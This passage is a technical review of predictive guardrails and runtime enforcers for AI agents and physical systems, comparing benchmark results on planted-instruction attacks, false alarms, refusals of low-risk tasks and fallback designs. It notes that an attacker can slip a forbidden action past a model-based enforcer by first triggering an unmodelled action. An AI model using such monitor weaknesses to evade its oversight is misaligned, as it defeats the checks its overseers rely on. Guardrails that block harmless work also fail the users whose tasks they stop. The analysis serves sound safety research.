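SafePred had the best result in every column. Its lead over HarmonyGuard in compliance was six runs on OS-Harm and four on WASP. On WASP, the reactive guardrail produced an improvement of 38 percentage points, compared with SafePred's 43. This is not surprising, since a planted instruction is visible on the page and a guardrail can often recognise it without predicting anything.

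Delayed harm is a better test of foresight. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as a password stored in plain text. The unguarded agent already complied in 41 of them. With SafePred, it complied in all 44. It also did so with a general safety prompt, but then it completed only one task. Without SafePred's long-term prediction, compliance fell back to 41 and completions fell from 11 to 10. The 11 is calculated from the results on the other 56 tasks, because the 35% that the paper prints for these 44 is actually the rate for all 100. The long-term prediction therefore made a difference in about three runs, which is encouraging but not much evidence.

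The safety rules came from the papers that introduced the two benchmarks, so the predictor had a good description of what the tests would count as a violation. A company that writes its own rules may not describe violations as accurately. Chen and colleagues found that vague rules limit the method even when the model predicts the next state correctly.

The agent's completion rate on OS-Harm depended heavily on the predictor. It completed 35% and 38% of the tasks with the two best predictors, and between 19% and 24% with the others, about as many as without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues report that open models without further training often mistook reasonable exploration for high risk. An agent looking for a setting may have to open several wrong menus, and a weak predictor could treat each of them as a departure from the task. They also trained a small model on about 1,400 answers from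 larger ones. With that model as the predictor, compliance was 94% and completion 23%, but the training answers also came from OS-Harm, so these results are weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

In a separate test on recorded WASP runs, SafePred wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe steps. At that rate, only about one in ten 50-action tasks would finish without a safe step being blocked. HarmonyGuard wrongly flagged 5.2% of safe steps, and another reactive guardrail, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, flagged 2.5%. On OS-Harm, SafePred used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unguarded agent and took three times as long.

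*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests a guardrail for agents that operate a phone. Its model describes in words the screen that an action would lead to, and the guardrail ends the task if the model considers the action unsafe. The model answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 83.2% for people. When it judged 204 complete runs, it missed 21 of the 102 unsafe runs and flagged 41 of the 102 safe ones. The guardrail still reduced the share of high-risk tasks that an agent based on Gemini 3.1 carried out from 46% to 16%, going by the published composite scores. But refusals of low-risk tasks rose from zero to 26%.

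### Why high accuracy can hide missed risks

Let π be the share of actions that are risky, r the predictor's recall (the share of risky actions that it flags), and f its false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions that it flags). Then

accuracy = π r + (1 − π)(1 − f).

If 5% of actions are risky, recall has a weight of only 5% in this sum. Take 1,000 actions, of which 50 are risky:

| Predictor | Risky actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
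|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% | undefined |
| Seldom warns | 10 | 10 | 95% | 20% | 50% |
| Often warns | 40 | 100 | 89% | 80% | 29% |

The predictor that warns often has the lowest accuracy, but it catches four times as many risky actions as the one that seldom warns. It also blocks 90 more harmless actions, so which of the two is better depends on how much harm a missed violation does. Accuracy alone can't settle this, and it doesn't distinguish the predictor that seldom warns from one that never does.

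The formula also helps with published results that lack a recall figure. SafePred had an accuracy of 90.6% and a false alarm rate of 4.5% on the recorded WASP steps. Its recall was therefore about 47% if one step in ten was risky, and about 71% if one in five was.

In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much SafePred catches as part of testing a competing guardrail. On four benchmarks, SafePred intervened in 15% to 38% of unsafe runs and 1% to 44% of safe ones. On two of them it stopped a larger share of safe runs than of unsafe runs, which is worse than stopping runs at random. Rivals have little reason to get the best out of a method they want to beat, and SafePred depends heavily on its predictor and rules, but these results are still far from 97.6%.

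Zhao and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind. They gave seven models the beginning of a recorded run and asked whether a particular action would be risky. This was either the action just proposed or one up to five actions later. The runs came from two benchmarks, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit covers digital office work with limits on tools, data and information flow. IS-Bench covers simulated household tasks, for which the models predicted at most two actions ahead.

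For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. On the office tasks, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later action than at the first, whichever rules and prediction method were used. At the sixth action, this model had higher accuracy but lower recall when it predicted the future step by step than when it predicted the risk directly. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept fairly steady recall with direct prediction, and some models' recall recovered at later steps of the household tasks.

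The scoring is stricter than a guardrail needs. Suppose an agent reads a report, drafts a summary, publishes private data and confirms that it has finished. The correct answers are "safe, safe, risky, safe". A predictor that places the leak one step too late gets two answers wrong, even though its warning would have come in time. Some of the recall lost at longer horizons may therefore reflect timing errors, which a guardrail could tolerate.

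### Advice and mandatory checks

Zhao and colleagues then let the predictors influence running agents, to three degrees:

- No prediction: the agent acts without a predictor.
- Optional advice: the agent can ask the predictor about an action and decides for itself what to do with the answer.
- Mandatory check: the predictor assesses every eligible action, and a gate blocks those with too high a risk. The agent then revises its proposal, and the gate checks the new version.

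Four models served as agents, and in the main tests each one was also its own predictor. On the office tasks, the safety score starts from 100 and loses points for breaches of the limits. The completion score, also out of 100, gives partial credit. Each cell below shows safety first and completion second:

| Agent | No prediction | Optional advice | Mandatory check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
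| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Advice made two agents slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The mandatory check raised all four agents' safety scores, a better result than the paper's title suggests, although GLM's completion fell by 8.4 points and GPT's by 4.7. Small differences in this table may be due to chance. The paper lists three baselines for the Qwen agent without a predictor, and their safety scores range from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's 2.7-point gain from the mandatory check is not much larger than that 2-point spread.

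Using a different model as the predictor did not improve the results. When Gemini-3.7-Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the predictions for the Qwen agent, advice lowered the agent's safety score by 5.9 and 4.8 points respectively. The mandatory check raised it by 2.7 and 3.7 points, compared with 8.3 when Qwen made its own predictions.

One problem with advice was that the agents often didn't ask for it. They consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of the office runs. After consulting it, they nearly always changed their next action, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20% and was zero for GPT.

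For the household tasks, the main measure is the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe. The mandatory check raised this share from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, lowered it from 28.3% to 21.2% for GLM, and changed it by less than two percentage points for Qwen and GPT. Chance seems to play an even larger part here. GPT never asked for advice in these tasks, yet its share fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when advice was available, so predictions cannot have caused the drop. GLM's loss of seven points is therefore hard to interpret, though Gemini's gain of nearly 13 looks more reliable.

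With mandatory checks, the average office task took 850,448 tokens, 6.31 times the 134,711 it took without prediction. Household tasks took 3.15 times as many tokens with the checks. Token use rises because every check repeats the history and the rules, and every block leads to a new proposal and another check.

One household run shows how checking an action again can undo a correct block. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked this, and the predictor suggested switching the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulator did not support switching that strip off, so the agent proposed pouring again with the hazard unchanged. This time the predictor mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate let the action through. The run failed both its safety check and its goal check.

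### What happens when the predictions are wrong on purpose

If foresight produces the gain in safety, worse predictions should shrink it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the office tasks by altering what the predictor sent to the agent and the gate. These are the results for Qwen:

| Feedback | Verdict used by the gate | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
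| Normal prediction | Original | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | Original | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted prediction | Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | From a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

In the test with irrelevant text, the agent received a remark such as one about the folders in its workspace instead of an explanation. Compared with normal predictions, safety rose by 3.46 points and completion fell by 10.49. This shows that the explanation helps the agent finish its task and that the safety score does not depend on it, at least for Qwen. Zhao and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the gain in safety need not come from the content of the prediction. That conclusion is too strong, because the gate still used the original verdict and could go on blocking actions that the predictor had flagged as dangerous.

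Inversion also reverses the verdict, so the gate blocks actions the predictor classifies as safe and releases those it classifies as dangerous, yet the safety score still rises to 90.1. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so the inverted gate blocks most of what the agent tries to do, and an agent that does very little breaks few rules. It is an old problem that an enforcer can be sound by never releasing anything. With Gemini, inversion produced a safety score of 100 and a completion score of 4.7.

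A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that a model predicts consequences well, unless task completion stays about the same. Qwen's result with normal predictions is respectable by that standard, since safety rose 8.3 points and completion fell only 1.2. With the inverted gate, safety rose 13.3 points and completion fell 70. Inversion changes both which actions the gate blocks and how many, so it can't separate the effect of good predictions from the effect of blocking in general. A fairer control would shuffle the original verdicts among the actions, so that the gate blocks just as often but at arbitrary moments. If safety stayed the same, blocking in general would explain the gain.

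Like Qwen, GLM became safer and less productive with irrelevant text. But Gemini scored lower on both safety and productivity, so the content of the explanation seems to have mattered for Gemini.

The sandbox test replaced the prediction with something more reliable. It ran the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and checked the actual result against the safety rules. Qwen and GLM were no safer than with normal predictions. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and its completion score rose slightly. Violations remained with all three models. If bad predictions were the main problem, the sandbox should have helped more. A sandbox shows what one action does, but not what the agent will do afterwards, and it detects only the harm that its checks cover.

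Some of the recorded reasoning suggests another explanation. In one run with optional advice, an agent asked the predictor about a compliance report before filing it. The predictor found no violation, the agent took this as confirmation and filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule. The agent and the predictor were the same model, so the predictor could easily miss what the agent had missed. In other runs, agents without a predictor foresaw risks themselves. One switched off an electric fan before cleaning it. A predictor may have little to add when a hazard is that obvious.

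### Why the studies disagree

*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the content of a prediction can matter. They trained one model to summarise how a run is likely to continue, then judge the run's safety from that summary and the run so far. They rewarded summaries for resembling the real continuation and for leading to a correct judgement. On average across three benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7.2% of cases with the predicted summary and 12.3% without it. The rate was 5.2% with a summary of the true continuation, which no deployed guardrail could have.

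The model had learned to judge with a summary, so some of the loss without one may come from the unfamiliar format. The improvement with true summaries is harder to attribute to format, because only the content improved. When Xiong and colleagues made their guardrail stricter by rebalancing the rewards, the rate fell to 3.4%, but the agent completed 46% of harmless tasks instead of 68%.

The table shows safety and completion in percent or points, without and with the guardrail. Each study defines both measures differently, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

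| Study and test | Agent | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WASP | GPT-4o | 54.8 → 97.6 | 63.1 → 97.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen3-32B | 83.4 → 94.6 | 68.0 → 68.0 |
| Yu and colleagues, phone tasks | Gemini 3.1 | 54 → 84 | 93 → 69 |
| Zhao and colleagues, office tasks, mandatory check | GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |
| Lin and colleagues, re-test of SafePred | GPT-5.1 | 18.8 → 41.7 | 94.2 → 67.3 |

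Safety improved in every row. The results differ mostly on task completion, partly because the studies chose different tasks. WASP measures completion while the agent is under attack, so a guardrail that stops an attack can also help the agent resume its task. Yu et al. and Lin et al. measured completion on harmless tasks, where blocking an action usually only hinders the agent.

The agents also differed in how well they performed without help. GPT-4o completed only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks on its own, which left plenty of room for a stronger model's advice to improve its results. The agents on Zhao and colleagues' office tasks already had completion scores of 84 to 90, and their predictor usually knew no more than they did. Xiong and colleagues also trained their model by rewarding predictions that led to correct judgements, while Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose models without such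 training.

The choice of baseline may matter most. All the rows above compare a guardrail with no guardrail, and a good reactive guardrail often provides most of the same improvement. In Lin and colleagues' test with running agents, their predictive guardrail handled 35 of 48 unsafe cases safely. TS-Guard, a reactive guardrail that judges each step without predicting the future, handled 32 safely, with the same completion rate on harmless tasks.

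Prediction had a clearer advantage on LPS-Bench, a benchmark about long plans in which the harm tends to come late. The unsafe rate was 84.2% without a guardrail, 32.3% with the best reactive guardrail and 7.5% with Xiong and colleagues' model. Their model had also learned from 75,180 labelled examples. A version trained without the prediction task had an unsafe rate of 21.1%, so a little under half of the model's lead over the best reactive guardrail may come from the training data and other differences between the models, and the rest from learning to predict.

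## Detecting that the system has left the model

If a system does something impossible under the model, the model is wrong, and there is good reason for an enforcer to stop relying on the model's predictions. The all-futures rule instead releases every action outside the model, as the database example showed.

### A fourth letter

In the file-format example of Pinisetty and colleagues, a valid string consists of letters followed by a single "!" or "?", and the simplest model contains only strings of three letters and a "!". Suppose the program writes a fourth letter. Pinisetty and colleagues assume that every input eventually matches the model, so this case is not among their results, but the outcome follows from their published algorithm:

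1. The model's automaton has a trap state for symbols that the model does not allow. This state is not accepting, and no transition leads out of it. The fourth letter takes the automaton there.
2. The enforcer checks whether the product A_ψ × B̄_φ still accepts anything. A_ψ accepts nothing from the trap state, so the result is empty whatever the policy is.
3. An empty result is the condition for release, so the enforcer writes the fourth letter to disk.
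4. The automaton stays in the trap state, so the enforcer also releases every later symbol.

An enforcer without a model would buffer each string until it is valid. The two enforcers compare as follows:

| Program writes | On disk with the wrong model | On disk without a model |
|---|---|---|
| abca! | abca! (valid) | abca! (valid) |
| abca, then crashes | abca (invalid) | nothing |
| ab!c | ab!c (invalid, and no later symbol can fix it) | ab! (valid) |

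The wrong model does no harm if the program goes on to finish its string properly. But the enforcer no longer prevents any violation, including ones that an enforcer without a model would stop easily. An attacker can get a forbidden action past it by first triggering one unmodelled action, even a harmless one.

The no-good-future rule fails in the other direction, by blocking valid output. After the fourth letter, the model contains no continuation, and therefore no good one, so the enforcer blocks the letter. If it queues blocked symbols, everything the program writes afterwards joins the queue, and even the valid string "abca!" never reaches the disk. If it discards them instead, it stays at "abc" and later accepts the "!", so the file has the right format but lacks a letter the program wrote.

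### Checking the run before predicting

The remedy is a separate conformance check before the release test. The enforcer checks whether the prefix, including the proposed action, is the beginning of at least one run in the model, which means that C(σ) is not empty. For automata, this takes almost no computation. The designer marks in advance every state of A_ψ from which no accepting state is reachable, and the enforcer looks for the mark after each action. In the file-format model, only the trap state is marked.

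*Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) builds this check into the definition of a monitor's verdicts. It calls the model an assumption and adds "out of model" to the usual verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown". The monitor reports "out of model" when no run of the model fits the observations, so an empty set of futures no longer counts as "true" or "false".

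In one of their examples, the property is that an event p never occurs, and under the model p occurs at most once. Let p be a machine fault. After the first fault, the verdict is "false". An operator repairs the machine and resets the monitor, which then checks the property from that point on but keeps its record of the past. Because the model allows only one fault, the new verdict is "true". If a second fault occurs, the verdict changes to "out of model", and no later observation changes it back.

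The method also works when the monitor cannot observe everything. The monitor keeps the set of all model states that fit the observations so far. At each step, it computes their possible successors and removes those that contradict the new observation. If the set becomes empty, the run has left the model. In a simulated bottling line, the monitor could not observe the fault that left a bottle unfilled, but in the model such a bottle stays unfilled. It therefore reported the violation at step 6, while a monitor without the model reported it at step 10. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*, later extended the approach to systems with infinitely many states.

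These experiments are evidence that a correct model gives earlier verdicts, but they don't show how well the fourth verdict, "out of model", works. In the main test, Cimatti and colleagues compared monitors with and without a model on 500 random runs. They generated every run to satisfy the model, so that verdict could not occur.

Ferrando and colleagues included runs that break the model. In some of their rover tests, the rover measured high radiation and then drove on to another waypoint instead of returning to the entrance. The conformance check rejected the run at the first illegal move, but by then the predictive part could already have reported that the mission would not complete. The failed check shows that this verdict is no longer supported, since a rover that ignores radiation might still complete its mission. However, an enforcer may already have acted on the verdict.

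Cost is no reason to leave the check out. Over 27 rover runs, monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event, of which the conformance check took 0.19. On larger artificial models the gap was much wider:

| States in the model | Conformance check per event | Prediction per event | Preparation before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.1 s |
| 50 | 0.3 ms | 7.6 ms | 1.8 s |
| 100 | 0.6 ms | 65 ms | 25 s |
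| 200 | 1.0 ms | 700 to 760 ms | 390 to 397 s |

Ferrando and colleagues attribute the overhead of prediction to their current implementation. A precomputed table like the one Pinisetty and colleagues use would avoid most of the computation at runtime.

The conformance checker has a permissive mode that ignores any event not in the model. This avoids alarms about irrelevant events, but the checker would also ignore the database agent's new "restart" call.

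### Checks derived from a physical model

A model of a tank or a car describes continuous quantities, so the check has to compare measurements rather than look up actions in a list. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such checks from models that already have a safety proof. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that the proof covers the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate, and that the checks are meant to establish this adequacy for the current run.

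Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. At least every ε seconds, a controller measures the level x and chooses a net inflow f, which is negative when the tank drains. The model assumes that the level then changes by exactly f litres per second. The derivation starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the previous measurement to the new one. Before deployment, a theorem prover turns this statement into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly. With m for the maximum level, x⁺ for the new level and t for the time since the last measurement, the result is

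−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f·t,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε.

If all of these hold, the step fits the model and the safety proof applies to it.

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres, the level is 95, and up to ten seconds can pass between measurements. The controller may then choose an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors, which would act as follows:

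- The controller monitor checks each choice before it takes effect. It would reject an inflow of 0.6.
- The model monitor checks the measured result. With an inflow of 0.5, the level should be 97 after four seconds. If it is 98, water is coming from somewhere else.
- The prediction monitor checks whether a choice would remain safe if the real tank deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the true inflow can be 0.1 higher than the chosen one, an inflow of 0.5 could raise the level to 101 in ten seconds, so the monitor would reject it.

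The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor may react too late. If a valve has failed badly and the next measurement comes after ten seconds, the first alarm could come at 103 litres. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no safety guarantee is possible unless there is a limit on how far the real system can deviate from the model. That limit is itself a modelling assumption. If it is too low, the prediction monitor leaves out some futures that could really occur, as any underapproximating model does.

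In a real tank, sensor and valve errors would also make the equation x⁺ = x + f·t fail at almost every step, so the monitor has to allow some slack. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with limited accuracy and actuators that do not follow the controller's commands exactly. The slack makes small deviations harder to detect. If each reading can be off by half a litre, a measured rise from 95 to 98 litres may be a true rise of only two litres. The model predicts a two-litre rise, so the check passes.

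### Errors that no single run reveals

One observed run is enough to show that the model leaves out a behaviour. If the model includes a behaviour that never appears in the runs, no finite number of them can prove that the system is incapable of it, because the behaviour may only be rare. Proving that requires an argument about how the system works, such as an analysis of its code. Runs under the enforcer provide even less evidence, because when it blocks an action, nobody sees what would have happened next.

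A conformance check can expose omissions in the model. These omissions cause missed violations under the all-futures rule but only spurious blocks under the no-good-future rule, so the check is more useful under the all-futures rule.

The check also detects less when the model is permissive. If the model contains every possible sequence, no run can leave it. Smoothing a Markov chain has nearly the same effect, because only transitions that the designer has ruled out can then trigger the check.

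Detecting a wrong probability requires a statistical test over many observations. In the earlier example, the model puts the hazard at 0.1% per step and the real hazard is 0.3%. A developer who raises an alarm at four or more violations in 1,000 steps will get a false alarm about 2% of the time if the model is right, but will detect the error only 35% of the time if it is wrong. With 5,000 steps and a threshold of ten violations, false alarms stay at about 3% and detection rises to 93%, but at the real hazard about 15 violations will have occurred on average by then. Common, harmless transitions are much quicker to test. If the model gives one a probability of 30% and the real figure is 50%, a hundred observations will almost always reveal the difference. However, a model can be accurate about common transitions and still be wrong about rare ones.

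The check can also miss two errors that don't show up in the sequence of actions. If the database agent loses permission to close connections, the database's responses change, but the agent's calls may not. If the program in the file-format example writes "abc" and crashes, the file is invalid, but "abc" is still the beginning of a modelled string and the enforcer has no further symbol to check. A model with deadlines can help with the second error, because a long enough wait can contradict it. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends assumption-based monitoring to timed automata, which can express such deadlines.

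### Alarms that come too late

When the unmodelled step is an action that the agent proposes, the enforcer can check the action before releasing it. This check can still come too late. In the database example, it would stop an unmodelled quit, but the enforcer would already have released the open, and blocking further actions cannot close the connection.

When the environment takes a step that the model doesn't include, the enforcer detects it only afterwards. Mitsch and Platzer note that suspending the program and handling the error may be enough for software, but that with a physical system nobody can go back in time and try something else. They prove that replacing a bad control decision before it reaches the actuators keeps the system safe. Their corresponding result for deviations in physical behaviour holds only if the replacement action begins when the deviation does, before any sensor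 could have measured it.

In the Tempe crash, comparing the pedestrian's predicted and measured positions might have revealed the error several seconds before impact. But each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the earlier positions needed for that comparison.

### False alarms from the check itself

A run can leave the model even when the agent does nothing wrong, and this is common if the developers learned the model from few records. Suppose an agent has 50 harmless habits, each of which appears independently in 1% of runs. A model learned from 30 runs will lack about 37 of them, and roughly 31% of new runs will contain at least one of the missing habits. With 300 recorded runs, the share falls to about 2.4%. Real agents probably have many rarer habits, so alarms would decline more slowly than in this example.

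Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent alarms as a sign that the model needs revision. The obvious revision is to add the harmless behaviour that the model lacks, but a developer who adds too much, for example by allowing any call after a failed write, also adds bad futures that cannot happen in the real system. The all-futures enforcer then makes more spurious blocks.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) derived a shield for a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. They based the shield on a verified model of the car and the vehicle ahead, and meant it to restrict the network's choices only while the observed behaviour matched the model. But the simulator differed from the model so much that a strict check would have switched the shield off in most situations. They therefore relaxed the check so that it tests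 only whether the current positions and speeds lie in the region that the safety proof covers, not whether the car got there in a way the model allows.

The relaxed check keeps the shield on but ignores some evidence of real errors. In the simulator's default configuration, the "brake" action only lowered a target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would get a new target of 15 and accelerate. A strict check could have caught this the first time it happened, but the relaxed check would pass as long as the car was still far enough from the vehicle ahead. Prebet and colleagues found the discrepancy by analysing the simulator by hand, then trained a new network whose brake action always slows a moving car.

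## Falling back to reactive enforcement

An enforcer that finds that its model is wrong can stop using it and enforce the policy without predictions. This loses nothing for some policies, but for others the enforcer gets stuck or switches too late, after releasing an action that only the model's predictions justified.

### What the enforcer loses without its model

In the framework of Pinisetty and colleagues, falling back means replacing the model ψ with the set of all action sequences. The release test requires every modelled continuation to satisfy the policy at some point. If all sequences are possible, one continuation is the empty one, in which the system does nothing more. It satisfies the policy only if the prefix already does, so the test becomes:

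release σ exactly when σ ∈ φ.

This is ordinary enforcement. An enforcer that follows this rule from the first action is sound for every run, including runs outside ψ.

The enforcer loses nothing by falling back to reactive enforcement when a policy forbids an event, such as "never delete the audit log", because the model gave it no advantage for that kind of policy. Once the run no longer matches the model, reactive enforcement is better because it still blocks the deletion.

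For the file-format policy, the only cost is delay, because the program can produce its letters without waiting for the disk.

The cost is much higher when the policy requires a later event that depends on the action the enforcer is holding. Pinisetty and colleagues give the example "every request should be followed by an acknowledgement". Without a model, this happens:

1. Application A sends a request. No acknowledgement has come yet, so the enforcer holds the request.
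2. Application B never receives the request, so it has nothing to acknowledge.
3. No acknowledgement arrives, so the enforcer never releases the request.

A predictive enforcer can release each request immediately if, in its model, B acknowledges every request it receives. If B actually ignores 1% of requests, each ignored request is a violation. Falling back to reactive enforcement prevents these violations, but it also stops the other 99% of requests, so it may do more harm than the model error.

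### Events that the enforcer cannot block

A reactive enforcer can enforce a policy that forbids an event as effectively as a predictive one only if it can block that event. Renard, Falcone and colleagues, in *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events*, study enforcers that can observe some events but cannot block or delay them.

In an example from Renard and colleagues, a user must authenticate before anything else happens on a shared storage device, and may write only while the device is unlocked. The enforcer can hold back writes, but it cannot control authentication, locking or unlocking. If the device locks after the user has authenticated, the enforcer holds any write until the device unlocks. The sequence "authenticate, lock, write, unlock" becomes "authenticate, lock, unlock, write". This reordering breaks transparency, so they use a weaker requirement.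 Events that the enforcer can block must keep their order among themselves, and all other events must pass immediately.

If the device locks before the user authenticates, the run permanently violates the policy and the enforcer can do nothing about it. Soundness is therefore guaranteed only from authentication onward. From then on, the enforcer releases a write only if no sequence of uncontrollable events could then force a violation.

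Renard and colleagues' approach resembles a shield's game against its environment, but their enforcer has no model of the system, so it assumes that any uncontrollable event can happen at any time. This can make it far too cautious. For example, a database might disconnect idle users by itself under a policy that forbids such timeouts. Without a model, the enforcer has to block every open, because a timeout could follow any of them. With a model in which timeouts take ten minutes and the agent always closes within one, the enforcer can release the open. Prediction can therefore help even when a policy only forbids something, and an enforcer that falls back to reactive enforcement loses that benefit.

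### Switching after the open

Suppose the enforcer in the database example has released the open, then finds that its model is wrong and switches to the ordinary rule.

If the agent can still close the connection, the switch may cause a deadlock. The agent proposes a write, and the enforcer holds it because "open, write" does not satisfy the policy. The agent then waits for the database to respond and never proposes the close. Refusing the write with an error message would be better, because the agent could then propose the close instead. Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer cannot do this, because it may not drop an action and release a later one. A practical fallback therefore needs more powers than their framework allows.

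If the agent has lost its permission to close connections, refusing the write doesn't help either. The enforcer can only hold the quit or accept a permanent violation. The soundness proof for ordinary enforcement doesn't apply, because it assumes the enforcer followed the ordinary rule from the start and so never released the open.

### A condition for safe fallback

The enforcer has to secure its way out before it releases an action. Let F be the fallback, meaning a fixed way of acting once the enforcer stops trusting the model. Let R be the set of situations from which F can satisfy the policy whatever the environment does, within stated limits. If the enforcer releases action a in situation x, let N(x, a) be the set of situations that could exist by the time F can take over. This includes whatever happens while the enforcer is detecting the problem and switching. The enforcer may release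 a only if

N(x, a) ⊆ R.

When an action fails this test, the enforcer blocks it and starts F. If the run starts in R and every released action passes the test, the run is still in R when the enforcer switches to F.

A compliant continuation must exist, and F must be able to carry it out. When the agent has lost its permission, a database administrator could still close the connection, but this doesn't help an enforcer that cannot reach the administrator. An enforcer with its own credentials for closing connections could release the open without relying on the agent, though it would still rely on the database accepting those credentials.

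R and N must also come from assumptions that still hold when the main model fails. This is often possible because F can be much simpler than the system it replaces. For example, the effect of closing a connection is much easier to predict than what an agent will do over the next hour.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the same idea with a car approaching a wall. A car that has not hit the wall is in an allowed state, but it is safe only if it can still stop. At speed v, with braking deceleration b and a delay of τ before the brakes act, stopping takes a distance of

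vτ + v²/(2b).

A wrong model of the fallback can be as dangerous as a wrong model of the system. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 seconds before braking and a deceleration of 8 m/s², needs 35 metres to stop. An enforcer that relies on these numbers would let the car continue until the wall is 38 metres away. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 5 m/s², the car needs 50 metres and hits the wall at about 11 m/s.

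### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a control engineering design with a built-in fallback. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes it, an advanced controller normally runs the system while a simpler baseline controller stands by. Engineers verify only the baseline controller. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system within its limits from that state onward. A decision module switches to the baseline controller before the system leaves the recoverable states.

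The decision module commonly uses a slightly smaller region so that it switches in time. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how often the module checks it. If a tank can fill at 2 litres per second and the module checks every half second, the margin is 1 litre.

Simplex needs no model of the advanced controller, which can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. But its guarantee depends on the baseline controller and the decision module working correctly. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the quality of the switching logic depends on how well the designer can describe the recoverable region. If the description is too narrow, the decision module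 switches when it doesn't need to.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove the need to verify the baseline controller in advance by checking its commands while the system is running. They prove that this is safe and apply it to groups of robots and F-16 aircraft whose controllers occasionally issue unsafe commands.

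Designers also have to decide when to return control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish unlatched systems, which return it as soon as the immediate danger is over, from latched systems, which wait for a separate condition such as a manual reset. After a model error, a latched system seems preferable because the danger may pass within seconds while the model is still wrong.

### Fail-safe trajectories

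A car in traffic has no fixed recoverable region, because the other vehicles keep moving. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, compute a new way out in every planning cycle:

1. A planner proposes a comfortable route based on the most likely movements of other road users.
2. The safety system computes every position that the others could reach without breaking traffic rules.
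3. It finds the last point on the route from which the car can still brake or swerve to safety, and plans an emergency manoeuvre from there.
4. The car may follow the route up to that point. If the next cycle produces a new route with a verified emergency manoeuvre, the car switches to it. Otherwise the car continues with the old route and its emergency manoeuvre.

The safety argument is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, and it always has a verified manoeuvre left over from an earlier cycle. The planner's prediction can therefore be wrong without causing a collision, as long as the safety system considered the movements that other road users actually make.

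Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated road users. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The car remained safe in all 127 experiments.

To find out how often the system would intervene in real traffic, the researchers also recorded four drives by a human on a 17 km route near Munich and analysed them afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, the system failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations (1.64%). Going by the published percentages, 47 of these interventions were justified, including 26 in which the driver was following too closely, and 54 were spurious. Of the spurious interventions, 33 occurred because the prediction lacked right-of-way rules and so included movements that the other drivers were not allowed to make. Another 14 came from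 failures of the optimisation software, and seven came from a single vehicle that turned into a parking area outside the map.

The spurious interventions would have been fairly mild. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30% before the system could verify a normal route again. But the system never controlled the car on these drives, so they don't show how other drivers would react to its braking.

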